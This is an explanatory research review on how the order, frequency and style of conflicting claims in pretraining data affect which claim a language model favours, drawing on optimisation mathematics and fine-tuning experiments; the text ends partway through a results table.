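# Does the order of claims in pretraining decide which one a language model believes?

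## What it means for a model to believe a claim, and how pretraining orders text

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers build one mainly by pretraining, in which they run trillions of words, mostly from the web, through the network. They adjust its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, so that it predicts those words better. During pretraining, the model stores in its weights nearly everything it can later state about the world without looking it up. The training text often contains conflicting claims, meaning two or more statements that give different answers to the same question. These conflicts arise because facts change, sources disagree, and people publish errors that others correct years later.

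For example, a football club might change its head coach, so that match reports from 2018 name one person and reports from 2023 name another. The old reports stay online, and nobody updates the fan pages. If someone asks a model trained on these pages who coaches the club, without supplying an article, it may give the name that came last in training, the one that came first, or the one that appears in the most documents. Other features of the text, such as its style or source, may also determine the answer.

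### How pretraining feeds text to a model

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary as the possible next one, and training penalises it for giving a low probability to the token that actually follows. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … the penalty, or loss, is

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

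The formula has no term for truth, date or source. A 2018 match report and a 2023 one count alike, token for token.

The model's weights change once per batch of text, not after every sentence. For each batch, the training algorithm computes a small change to the weights that would lower the loss on that batch, then applies it in one step. In simplified form, new weights = old weights − η × gradient, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) puts the usual batch at 100,000 to 4 million tokens, so a sentence about the coach is a tiny part of one batch. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, which is roughly 1.5 million steps.

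An epoch is one pass through the training set. Large runs often make little more than one. OLMo 2 was trained for between 1 and 1.5 epochs, depending on model size, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Some developers repeat their data much more. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes four epochs over 570 billion tokens of selected web text. With four epochs, it is less meaningful to say that one claim came first and another last, because the model sees every claim again in each pass.

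Pretraining usually presents documents in random order within an epoch, which is called shuffled training. A document's date then doesn't affect when it appears in the run. For example, Olmo 3's web pages come from 104 crawls ending in December 2024 and its Wikipedia text dates from March 2023, but a shuffled run can put a web page and a Wikipedia article in the same batch. Newer facts come later only in chronological training, where experimenters sort documents by date.

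The learning rate also changes during a run. Developers raise it from near zero during a short warm-up, often hold it level, and then let it decay. *MiniLingua* (2025) describes a small model for European languages whose learning rate rose to 0.0025 over 6,000 steps, stayed there for 40,000 steps, was cut to 0.0005 when progress slowed, and then fell linearly to zero over the final tenth of training. Olmo 3's learning rate instead fell gradually after warm-up. Under either schedule, other things being equal, a document near the end of training changes the weights less than it would have in the middle.

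The data at the end of training is also not a random sample of the rest. Many developers save selected data for last, a practice called mid-training, which Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025) review in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) notes that this data commonly arrives while the learning rate is falling fast. The share of selected data in the final stage varies. MiniLingua's final stage was 30% high-quality text and otherwise ordinary web pages, while *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) used only high-value data. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *Agaram 2.5B*, gave the decay stage of their Tamil model 6.5 of its 50 billion tokens. Olmo 3 followed its main run with 100 billion selected tokens, under 2% of the total. If a model believes a claim from this last portion, the reason may be the claim's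 late position, but it may also be the cleaner prose or question-and-answer format that such data often has.

Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model made partway through the run. A researcher can ask each copy the coach question in turn and see when the favoured name changes. Ettinger and colleagues released all their checkpoints, together with the training data.

### Last, first and most often

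A recency effect would make a model more likely to believe the claim that appears later in training, a primacy effect the one that appears earlier, and a frequency effect the one that appears more often. "Later" and "earlier" refer to position in the training run, not to calendar dates.

In web text the three are very hard to separate, starting with how the text is collected. Most open pretraining sets draw on Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes monthly snapshots of the web. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) report in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that each snapshot covers 2 to 3 billion addresses. Using a statistical model fitted to the 2020–2025 crawls, they estimate that about 40% of web domains belong to a persistent core that returns in every crawl. A page can therefore enter the pool repeatedly for years after it was written.

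Suppose ten pages from 2018 name coach A, ten pages from 2023 name coach B, and a crawler visits once a year through 2024. If no page disappears, the raw crawls hold 70 copies of the pages naming A and 20 of those naming B, only because A's pages are older and were crawled seven times instead of twice.

How far real corpora lean this way depends on how long pages last, and the evidence on that is mixed. *RefinedGAW* (2026) reports that in an archive of German academic websites, text not seen in any earlier crawl made up 92.4% of web-page tokens in February 2013 but only 40.5% in June 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes in what the crawler covered. By contrast, *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026), a study of South Slavic web text, found that only about 20% of the texts from one crawl turned up in the next, two years later. If pages disappeared steadily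 at that rate, the imaginary pages would leave about 18 copies for coach A and 14 for coach B. Pages can also disappear while their domains persist. When Paris and colleagues fitted their model to individual addresses in the German archive, the core shrank to about 6%.

Developers remove duplicates before training, which eliminates much of the excess but not all of it. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues discarded 67% of the documents in their filtered web pool as exact copies, some of which came from repeated crawls of the same site. They then looked for near-copies and kept the most recently crawled version of each, which favours newer claims. Older pipelines missed more duplicates. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) examined RedPajama, an open training set that included a Wikipedia download from March 2023. They found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were earlier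 versions that had come in through web crawls. Many of these earlier versions appeared several times, whereas the versions from the 2023 download usually appeared once. Deduplication had missed pairs that differed by as little as white space or citation numbers. It also wouldn't remove ten articles about coach A that were each written by a different journalist.

Shuffling the training text breaks the link between a claim's date and its position, but position still depends on frequency. If n mentions of the more frequent claim and m of the other are in random order, each mention is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one belongs to the more frequent claim is n/(n + m). With 70 and 20 mentions, that claim has a 78% chance of appearing last and, by the same reasoning, a 78% chance of appearing first. A researcher who inspects one shuffled run and finds that the model favours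 the claim that appeared last may therefore be seeing an effect of frequency. To separate the effect of order from those of date and frequency, researchers have to train again with the same claims and counts, changing only the order. This is expensive, and few have done it.

### How to tell which claim a model believes

In this report, a model believes a claim if it favours that claim when asked a relevant question with no supporting text in the prompt. This definition doesn't imply that the model has an inner life. Several different measurements fit the definition, and their results can disagree.

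The weakest test of belief compares the probabilities of two answers. A model assigns a probability to any string by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so a researcher can feed in "The head coach is" and check which name scores higher. Zhao and Zhu (2026) use this test in *Specialists Learn Faster* to decide when a model has adopted a correction. In one example, a fictional man's employer changes from Google to PepsiCo, and the update counts as complete once PepsiCo is more probable than Google. The test takes little compute and detects small shifts long before a model's written answers change. But a name can win the comparison even when both names have a low probability, and each extra token lowers a name's probability, which puts long names at a disadvantage.

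Letting the model write its own answer removes the forced choice, but it can give a different answer from the comparison, even with the same weights. Suppose a model gives Adam Nowak a probability of 0.30, Jan Kowal 0.25 and Jan Wilk 0.20. In a direct comparison, Nowak is more probable than either of the others. But greedy generation, which takes the most probable token at each step, produces Jan Kowal. It starts with "Jan" because the two Jans have a combined probability of 0.45, then continues with "Kowal" because Kowal is more probable than Wilk.

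Neither test shows whether the model links each coach to the right period. Researchers check this with dated queries, which name a year, and undated queries, which leave the period open. Zhao and Zhu count an answer to a dated query as correct if it held at any point in that year, and they expect the latest value for an undated query. A model that names A for 2018 and B when the question has no date has learned both claims and resolved the conflict. If it names B for every year, either it has lost the older claim or the question fails to retrieve it. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, built a larger test of this kind, with 20,148 questions that each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They compare each response with the correct answers for every year, which separates outdated answers from invented ones. One of their scores cuts an answer's remaining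 credit by a fifth for each year it is out of date, so a three-year-old answer keeps about half its credit.

Rewording the question is a harder test of belief. *Temporal Referential Consistency* (2025) asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to identify coaches, sometimes by date and sometimes by predecessor or successor. Asked who coached Legia Warsaw right after July 1971, the model named Edmund Zientara. Asked who followed Zientara, it gave 1980 as the year he left. Asked who came before him, it named a man whose term it dated from 1983 to 1985. These answers cannot all be right. A researcher who had tried only one wording would have concluded that the model had a settled belief.

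A model that believes a claim more deeply also uses it in inferences and maintains it when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) devised tests for both, using models they had deliberately trained on false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F. To test inference, they asked for code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the temperature. To challenge the claim, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, or had a second model argue against it for four turns. They also compared the model's internal activity on the false claims with its activity on true ones, which is a different kind of evidence and needs to be considered separately.

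In one of their cases, two measures of belief gave opposite results. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse-cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find what was wrong with a passage that stated it. It is hard to say which result shows what the model believes. By the definition above, the inverse-cube law counts as a belief, but not as a deeper one, so anyone reporting that one claim "won" has to say which test it won. Much of the evidence on training order rests on the less demanding tests. For example, the small models that Zhao and Zhu trained from scratch on synthetic biographies could hardly have critiqued a claim.

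### Order in a prompt is a different matter

Other researchers study what happens when conflicting statements appear one after another in the prompt, the text a user gives a trained model. They also use the terms "primacy" and "recency", so readers can easily mistake their results for findings about training.

The largest recent example is *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026), which compared 39 models, from systems with a billion parameters up to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Each prompt listed 46 categories and repeatedly assigned new values to them, such as "impressionism" and later "baroque" for visual art. Every category received between 3 and 300 values. The researchers then asked for either the first value or the most recent one, using the same lists for both questions. With 3 values per category, the models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, accuracy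 fell to 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. All 39 models did better on first values over the whole range, though the gap ran from very large in OpenAI's o1 to slight in Claude 4.5 Opus. When models got the latest value wrong, 56% of the time they gave another value from the same category, and on short lists those values came mostly from near the start. Earlier information interfered with recall of later information more than the reverse.

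The pattern does not always hold, even for prompts. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, gave the older model GPT-J lists of up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar" and found that it best recalled those near the start and end of the list. In a second family of models, early facts had this advantage at every model size, but late facts had it only at some.

None of this bears directly on training order. In a prompt, all the competing values are present at once, the weights stay fixed, and the question specifies a position in the list, whereas nobody asks a model which coach appeared first in its training data. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early tokens influence everything that follows because the attention mechanism lets each token draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. They did not test this explanation, and they distinguish their subject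 from the forgetting that weight changes cause during training. The explanation also does not carry over to training order, because two documents a million steps apart never share a prompt. The earlier document can affect how the model processes the later one only through its changes to the weights, which every batch in between has changed again.

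## What the mathematics of training predicts

Suppose a training set contains 100 identically worded sentences about the football club's coach, 90 naming coach A and 10 naming coach B. Nothing before the name shows which one is coming. The model therefore has to settle on one probability p for B and, if it wastes nothing on other names, 1 − p for A. Its average loss on the name is

loss = −[0.9 log(1 − p) + 0.1 log p]

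The average loss is lowest where 0.9/(1 − p) = 0.1/p, which gives p = 0.1. With natural logarithms, the loss there is about 0.33, compared with 0.69 at p = 0.5. A model that gave A 99% would also have a higher loss, 0.47, because each of the ten sentences about B would then have a loss of 4.6. The same calculation shows that, for any mixture, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the claims.

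The training loss is a sum over sentences, so it does not depend on their order. A converged model, meaning one whose loss further training cannot lower, should therefore show an effect of how often each claim appears but no effect of order. Shuffling the data favors this outcome because every stretch of training then contains roughly the same nine-to-one mixture of claims A and B. Greedy generation would make the frequency effect look total, because it would name A every time even though the model still gave B a probability of 10%.

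Frequencies here are conditional on the preceding text. If all the sentences about A began "In 2018" and all those about B began "In 2023", a model that used the year could reduce its loss on the name to zero, and the two claims would no longer compete. Zhao and Zhu show that the most a model can reduce its loss by using the year equals the mutual information between the year and the answer, given the person and the attribute. In the coach example, that is the whole 0.33. But in a stretch of chronological training where every report names A, the year adds no information. Zhao and Zhu calculate a gain close to zero for their date-ordered biographies, because date order removes most of the immediate benefit of learning dates.

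Frequency matching also provides a baseline for experiments. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. A frequency-matching model would give the correct solution half the probability. If the error could take twelve forms and the model had not memorised which one it saw, the other half would be spread over all twelve, and the correct solution would easily beat any single wrong one. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the possible wrong answers. When all the errors followed one false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, and comparing only answers of equal length removed about half of the shortfall from 50%. With random errors, the largest of the four models (86 million parameters)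 gave the correct solution 59%. Frequency matching is thus a fair first approximation, but a model can deviate from it depending on how the errors are structured.

### Why order can matter at all

Real pretraining stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Two steps are enough to show the consequences. The starting weights are θ₀, the learning rate is η, and the losses on a text stating claim A and a text stating claim B are L_A and L_B. The gradients g_A and g_B list the slopes of these losses at θ₀, one slope per weight. The Hessians H_A and H_B are tables of second derivatives, which describe how each slope changes when each weight changes.

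A step on A moves the weights to θ₀ − ηg_A. At this new point the gradient of L_B is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. Taking the step on B from there gives

A then B: θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

and the same reasoning with the letters exchanged gives

B then A: θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B

Everything up to the last term is identical, so the difference is

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

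*Commute Your Domains* (Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, 2025) derives this expression, called a Lie bracket, for training on several kinds of text. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that for smooth losses the error in the two-step version is at most a constant times η³. Order matters because the first step changes the gradient that the second step follows. Halving the learning rate cuts the effect of one swap to about a quarter.

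The formula predicts a recency effect only in some cases. Multiplying the difference by g_B shows which order gives the lower loss on B. The result is η²(g_B·H_B g_A − g_B·H_A g_B). Where the losses curve upwards, the second term lowers B's loss when B comes last. If the two texts pull the weights in opposite directions, the first term lowers it too, which produces a recency effect. But two match reports that disagree about the coach still agree about the club, the league and the grammar. Where they agree, their gradients point the same way, so the first term raises B's loss and can outweigh the second. Recency is therefore the natural prediction only for the disputed name.

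Sweeney tested the formula by fine-tuning models on two datasets in both orders and checking whether the formula correctly predicted which order would give the lower loss on a third. With one step per dataset, it was right 98.1% of the time for instruction data and 98.9% for preference data. With 20 steps, those figures fell to 73.1% and 72.2%. In a larger set of trials on a Llama model with 50 steps per dataset, it was right 65.3% of the time. The formula is a local approximation, and two documents in a pretraining run may be a million steps apart.

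Even over short distances, the formula's predictions don't carry over from one sample of data to another. In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, Piontkovskaya and Nikolenko (2026) measured order effects in nine transformers of up to 7 billion parameters. When they used the same small batches for the prediction and the training steps, the measured effect matched the predicted one almost perfectly, with a median ratio of 1.002. When they calculated the formula on one sample, trained on a second and tested on a third, it failed to predict the effects. The algebra is right, but the quantity it depends on varies too much between samples for anyone to forecast which coach a model will name. The step size at which order began to matter also varied about a thousandfold between models and pairs of tasks.

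The closest thing to a pretraining test is an experiment by Rukhovich and colleagues, who trained a small GPT-2 model on English and Russian. From several checkpoints, they ran 4,000 steps with more of one language, then 4,000 with more of the other, keeping the totals equal. Models generally did better on the language that had the larger share at the end. Losses were around 3, and they changed by only 0.02 to 0.04 in the run that branched off at step 2,000 and by 0.004 to 0.013 in the one that branched off at step 20,000. The formula predicted the direction correctly at three of the four checkpoints. English and Russian text do not contradict each other, so this is evidence that order affects how well a model predicts each kind of text, but only indirect evidence about conflicting claims.

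### Ninety As and ten Bs

A model with one adjustable number shows how such small effects can add up. Let z be the log-odds of B over A, that is log(p/(1 − p)), so that z = 0 means the two are equally likely. Each exposure moves z by a step size s times the prediction error:

- after a B, z rises by s(1 − p)
- after an A, z falls by s × p

This is gradient descent on the usual loss. If this answer were the only one the network could adjust, s would be the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient of z, so it depends on both the step size and how strongly the weights affect the answer.

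Starting from z = 0, the same 90 As and 10 Bs lead to very different places.

| Order of the exposures | Step size | Final probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 As, then 10 Bs | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 10 Bs, then 90 As | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Shuffled | 0.5 | 0.10 on average |
| 90 As, then 10 Bs | 0.5 for the As, 0.1 for the Bs | 0.06 |

In the first row, the model ends up favoring B after ten recent exposures, even though A appeared nine times as often. After 90 As, the probability of B is 0.023. Another A would barely move z, because the model already assigns A a high probability. The first B has a prediction error of 0.98 and moves z more than forty times as far as another A would. After nine Bs the two claims are almost equally probable, and the tenth puts B ahead. In the reverse order, the ten Bs raise the probability of B to 0.83, and five As bring it back below one half.

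Repetition entrenches a claim, but only slowly. After n As in a row, z is roughly −log(s × n), so ten times as many As lower it by only another 2.3. With a step size of 0.5, B needs 5 exposures to overtake A after 9 As, 10 after 90 and 14 after 900. Zhao and Zhu's law for how much training an update takes also starts from the log-odds gap and how fast training closes it.

The last row of the table uses the same order as the first, but B ends at 0.06. With the step size cut to a fifth, the Bs would need about 47 exposures to draw level. A falling learning rate can therefore cancel a recency effect. Anyone who tested only the finished model might mistake the result for a primacy effect, but the As' advantage comes from their larger steps and greater number.

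The shuffled row is an average because the result of a single shuffle depends on where its last few Bs fall. Even when the Bs are evenly spaced, one after every nine As, the finite step size keeps the model's probability of B from settling at B's frequency of 0.1. The probability eventually swings between about 0.08 just before each B and 0.12 just after it.

In this example, both Hessians are p(1 − p) and the gradient is p for A and −(1 − p) for B, so the formula for swapping two steps reduces to s²p(1 − p). This is always positive, so putting B second always helps B. Starting from z = 0, one swap changes z by only 0.0622, close to the predicted 0.0625. But changing the order from 90 As followed by 10 Bs to 10 Bs followed by 90 As takes 900 swaps of neighbours, which together change z by 3.9.

 

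The wide gap between 0.55 and 0.02 depends on the large step size of 0.5, because a strong recency effect requires each exposure to change the answer noticeably. With a step size of 0.01, B ends at about 0.41 in either order, and 100 exposures are too few for the model to reach the true frequencies. The step size may well be small in pretraining, where one sentence is a tiny part of its batch.

### Unrelated text, capacity and weight decay

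The example has no other training between exposures, but in pretraining, millions of documents about other things come in between and adjust the same weights. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) gives an unusually clear measurement of the damage this does to earlier learning. Its 4-billion-parameter model learned to recall which of 201 million web pages people click on after a given search. The training pairs came in random order, so a pair's position was unrelated to its difficulty.

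The sum of the learning rates over all steps after an exposure predicted forgetting. A pair stayed among the model's top ten answers while that sum was below about 0.29, was half forgotten by 0.42 and was gone above 0.56. At the run's peak learning rate of 0.0001, a sum of 0.42 corresponds to 4,200 steps. Most of the later training was on other searches, so a model can forget a claim even when later training doesn't contradict it.

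The model forgets both claims as training continues, but it has been forgetting the earlier one for longer. How long the later claim keeps its advantage depends on the shape of the forgetting curve. If a claim's effect on the model fades exponentially, the ratio between the later and earlier claims' effects stays the same while both weaken. If the effect fades as a power of the number of training steps since the model saw the claim, two claims 1,000 steps apart have almost equal effects after another million steps.

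Limited capacity could also matter, since a model without room for both claims might have to drop one. *Octen-WebGR* found little evidence of this. Increasing the number of pages from 8 million to 32 million did not make the model remember each pair less well when the amount of later training was equal. The model stored about 0.66 bits per parameter, compared with a published estimate of 2 bits for synthetic facts seen 1,000 times each. Interference from later updates is therefore the more likely cause of forgetting here, though capacity could still be a limit in other models.

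Weight decay separately biases a model towards recent text. AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step before adding the new update, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay setting. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, showed that this makes the weights a moving average of past updates, with a memory of roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a λ of 0.1, which *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives as typical, the memory is about 33,000 steps. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) links this shrinkage of the weights to the forgetting of training examples. Weight decay cannot be the only cause, because *Octen-WebGR* used none.

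A falling learning rate works against this pull. The contribution of update i to the final weights is proportional to

η_i × (1 − η_{i+1}λ) × (1 − η_{i+2}λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

where T is the last step. Early updates lose out through the long product, and the very last ones through their own small η_i. If the learning rate falls in a straight line from η to zero, the contribution is largest at a distance of √τ from the end, as a fraction of the run, where τ = 1/(ηλT). When the memory is 1% of the run, the best position is a tenth of the run before the end. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, did find that models retained text from shortly before the end better than the final text.

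They also found that this formula overstates the influence of early text. They explain this with a simplified model in which the best weights for each batch shift as the rest of the network changes. An early update may therefore survive in the final weights but be of little use, because it suited the network as it was at the time.

### Optimiser memory

AdamW also keeps a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, and steps along that average instead of the latest gradient. With the common setting of 0.9, 10% of a gradient takes effect immediately, another 9% at the next step, and so on. In *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026), Sweeney shows that momentum makes the order effect shrink in proportion to η, instead of η² as it does without momentum. By the end of a 16-step window, the first gradient has had 81% of its effect and the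 last only 10%, so the terms proportional to η no longer cancel when two texts change places. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, the fitted exponent was 0.998 with momentum and 1.988 without it.

If training stopped at the end of the window, this would favour the earlier claim. If training continues, the optimizer applies the remaining 90% of the last gradient over the following steps, and after 50 of them less than 1% is left. In *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2025) likewise treat such memory as short enough to replace with a small correction to the loss. Bergsma and colleagues found that switching momentum off barely changed which parts of the run a model retained. Momentum should therefore make little direct difference when two reports on the coach are thousands of steps apart.

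Small effects can still build up if the order is consistent. Sweeney calculates that over N windows, order effects can grow with N if the order is consistent, but only with √N if the data is independently reshuffled, because the effects partly cancel. Over 10,000 windows, that is a factor of 10,000 for a consistent order and 100 for reshuffling. The factor of 10,000 assumes that later training does not erase or magnify the effects. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) describes the same contrast inside the momentum average, where a signal shared by consecutive batches accumulates and unrelated signals partly cancel.

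A single training run is still noisy when the data is shuffled. Sweeney fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 different shuffles of each. The mixtures differed only slightly in average loss, and at the highest learning rate, a comparison based on one shuffle of each ranked them in the wrong order 43.7% of the time. If two claims have nearly equal support, the one the model believes could change just as easily from one shuffle to the next.

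## Experiments with shuffled contradictions: repetition, style and coherence

When researchers scatter two conflicting claims at random through the training text, neither consistently comes first. Chance may still favor one claim for a single fact, but this averages out over a thousand facts. Any remaining preference must come from something other than order, such as how often a claim appears or the style of the text that states it. These experiments measure the influences that an effect of order would have to outweigh, but not the effect itself.

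### Style and spelling

The basic design comes from *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers invented 1,000 people and gave each one two biographies that disagreed about birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. The two biographies were in different styles, such as those of a newspaper and a novel. The researchers wrote 50 templates per style with GPT-4's help and used five of them to state each version of a person's life. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an already pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on this small dataset for five epochs. The model saw both versions equally often and in every epoch. Because the people were fictional, it had no earlier belief about them.

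To see which version had won, the researchers compared the probabilities of two short test sentences, s_A and s_B, one for each claim. Their preference score is the share of the N test pairs in which the claim from style A was more probable:

Pr(A, B) = (number of pairs with p(s_A) > p(s_B)) / N

A score of 50% means no preference. Every win counts equally, whether the winning claim is barely ahead or far ahead.

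| Comparison | Birth date | Employer | Average of all five details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers over novels | 80.1% | 55.0% | 63.9% |
| Scientific reports over novels | 75.5% | 60.2% | 61.8% |
| Newspapers over social media | 77.6% | 52.5% | 60.7% |
| Good over poor spelling | 74.5% | 54.0% | 59.5% |
| Scientific reports over social media | 76.0% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Newspapers over scientific reports | 48.3% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
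| Social media over novels | 52.9% | 45.8% | 50.2% |

The preference for formal text was only moderate. The novel's version still beat the newspaper's more than a third of the time. Birth dates also account for much of the effect. Without them, the average preference for newspapers over novels falls to 59.9%, and the average preference for good spelling falls to 55.7%.

The test sentences were plain statements, which might have favoured the plainer training texts. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test with sentences in a novel's style, and newspapers still won 64.8% of the pairs. However, the score for birth dates fell from 80.1% to 57.0%, while the score for majors rose from 63.7% to 83.5%. The overall preference for newspapers therefore held in both styles, although the results for particular kinds of fact depended on the wording of the test.

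Other models showed the same preference to different degrees. Pythia-6.9B, which belongs to a family of open models in many sizes, favored newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time. Two models that the researchers trained on Chinese text did so 57.2% and 60.1% of the time. The preference was stronger in larger Pythia models.

There are at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned during pretraining that newspapers tend to agree with other text and novels don't, or formal prose may simply be easier to learn from. When Li and colleagues trained on one style at a time, with no conflicts, the model learned facts from newspapers and scientific reports faster and ended with higher accuracy, which fits both explanations. In the one-number model of the previous section, if one style produced a larger step per exposure, the language model would favor claims in that style at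 equal counts even if it had learned nothing about which texts are reliable.

### Agreement with other text

Li and colleagues argue for the first explanation. They hypothesize that a model learns which features of a text accompany claims that other texts confirm, and then learns more from texts with those features. To test this, they needed features that meant nothing to the model beforehand, so they began texts with "According to" and an invented newspaper name from one of two groups, A and B.

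For some of the people, a newspaper in group A contradicted one in group B, and additional neutral texts supported A's version m times and B's version n times. For the remaining people, there was only one text from each group, and no neutral texts supported either version. If the model favoured A's claims about these people, it must have generalised from the first set.

With equal support, the preference score stayed close to 50%. As support shifted towards A, A's score rose for all five details. At a ratio of 9:1, the score kept rising until about the tenth epoch, so the model needed a lot of training to learn the pattern.

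In a harder version, every text cited the same source, *Global News*, and only the volume number differed. Group A had random numbers below 1,000 and group B had random numbers above 1,000. The model learned this distinction too. Volume numbers normally follow the order of publication, so a model can apparently learn to favour text marked as coming from one period if other text agrees with it. In shuffled training, this could make a model favour newer claims without any recency effect, because the cue is in the text rather than the training order.

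Li and colleagues then tested the preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when neutral texts supported both styles equally, and it reversed when they supported the novels 9:1. A modest amount of contrary evidence can therefore override a style preference from pretraining. This doesn't prove that the preference arose from agreement, and they note that a causal test in pretraining was too expensive.

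Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, found a similar effect with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model. They described 60 fictional chatbots, each in two conflicting ways, once under the label "TechNews" and once under "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots they added unlabelled descriptions that matched one of the two sources. They then asked the fine-tuned model about the other 20. The model gave TechNews's answer in 98% of cases when the unlabelled text had always agreed with TechNews, and in 100% when it had agreed 90% of the time. With 75% agreement the figure was 92%, though it would have been about 75% if the model had chosen sources in proportion to their record. With 50% agreement it was 60%, so the labels may not have been balanced to begin with.

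In both experiments, the evidence about the sources was mixed in with the claims it helped to settle. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions that linked a made-up alias to a famous person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about the alias. Every definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did. In a second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases without any questions or answers.

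The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag, even though it had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, with practically the same training loss on each. Mixing the two stages produced an equally strong effect, so the evidence about a source doesn't have to come first.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the gradients discussed in the previous section. After the first stage, the gradients for definitions with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with the gradients for the matching questions, so a training step on such a definition also improves the answers. Two results complicate this explanation. The effect weakened as batches grew and almost disappeared when each step used the whole dataset, although the model also learned less overall under those conditions. And when the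 researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a new tag did better than those with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this second result.

Experiments with more realistic documents give less support to the idea that sources matter. Slocum and colleagues revised the documents they used to implant false facts, replacing invented people and institutions with famous ones, or removing all signs of authority. Neither change affected belief much. Replacing technical language with lay language weakened belief somewhat. It mattered more whether the documents agreed with each other and directly reinforced the false fact. These results may conflict less with those of Li and colleagues than they appear to, because the experiments differed in two ways. Li and colleagues' training data showed which newspapers other texts confirmed, whereas in Slocum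 and colleagues' experiments any advantage of a famous institution had to come from its reputation in pretraining. The false facts also had to compete with something the model already believed.

Released models offer only indirect evidence. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM-2 on claims that fact-checkers had investigated. Agreement with the fact-checkers rose from near chance in small versions to up to 80% in larger ones. This resembles the growth with size in Pythia, but the larger models may also have known more facts, and the fact-checkers' view may have been more common in the training text.

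### Do these preferences appear in training from scratch?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, where a model already trained on much of the web is trained further on a few thousand texts. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran one test from scratch, training a model with the 70-million-parameter Pythia design on an artificial language in which aliases stood for numbers from 0 to 99. The reliable tag again had an advantage. It was weak but statistically clear, so the effect doesn't require pretraining on ordinary text.

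*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) reports a related result for larger amounts of knowledge. Models trained on a mixture that was seven-eighths junk stored much less of the useful data when the junk resembled random facts. Putting a special token before every useful text, similar to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, recovered some of the lost storage, although nobody had told the models what the token meant. With the token, 300 exposures to each useful fact gave the same storage per parameter as 100 exposures without any junk. The junk took up capacity but did not contradict the useful facts, so the experiment shows that models can learn more from a marked source, but not that they favor its claims over contradictory ones.

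None of these experiments compares a newspaper's claim with a novel's during pretraining. The best evidence on style is that pretrained models already have the preference when fine-tuning starts.

### Random errors and coherent ones

In the mathematics experiments from the previous section, Krestnikov trained models from scratch, kept style and frequency equal, and varied only the structure of the errors. Each main corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. In the random condition, the errors were independent of each other, so 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11 in one problem and the next might contain a different kind of slip. In the coherent condition, a single false rule applied to every problem of a type, such as always expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

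The results depend heavily on the test. The pairwise test compares the correct solution only with the wrong one in the corpus, while the summed test compares it with all possible errors together. Frequency matching gives 50% on the summed test.

| Parameters | Random errors, pairwise wins | Random errors, correct share | Coherent errors, correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
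| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
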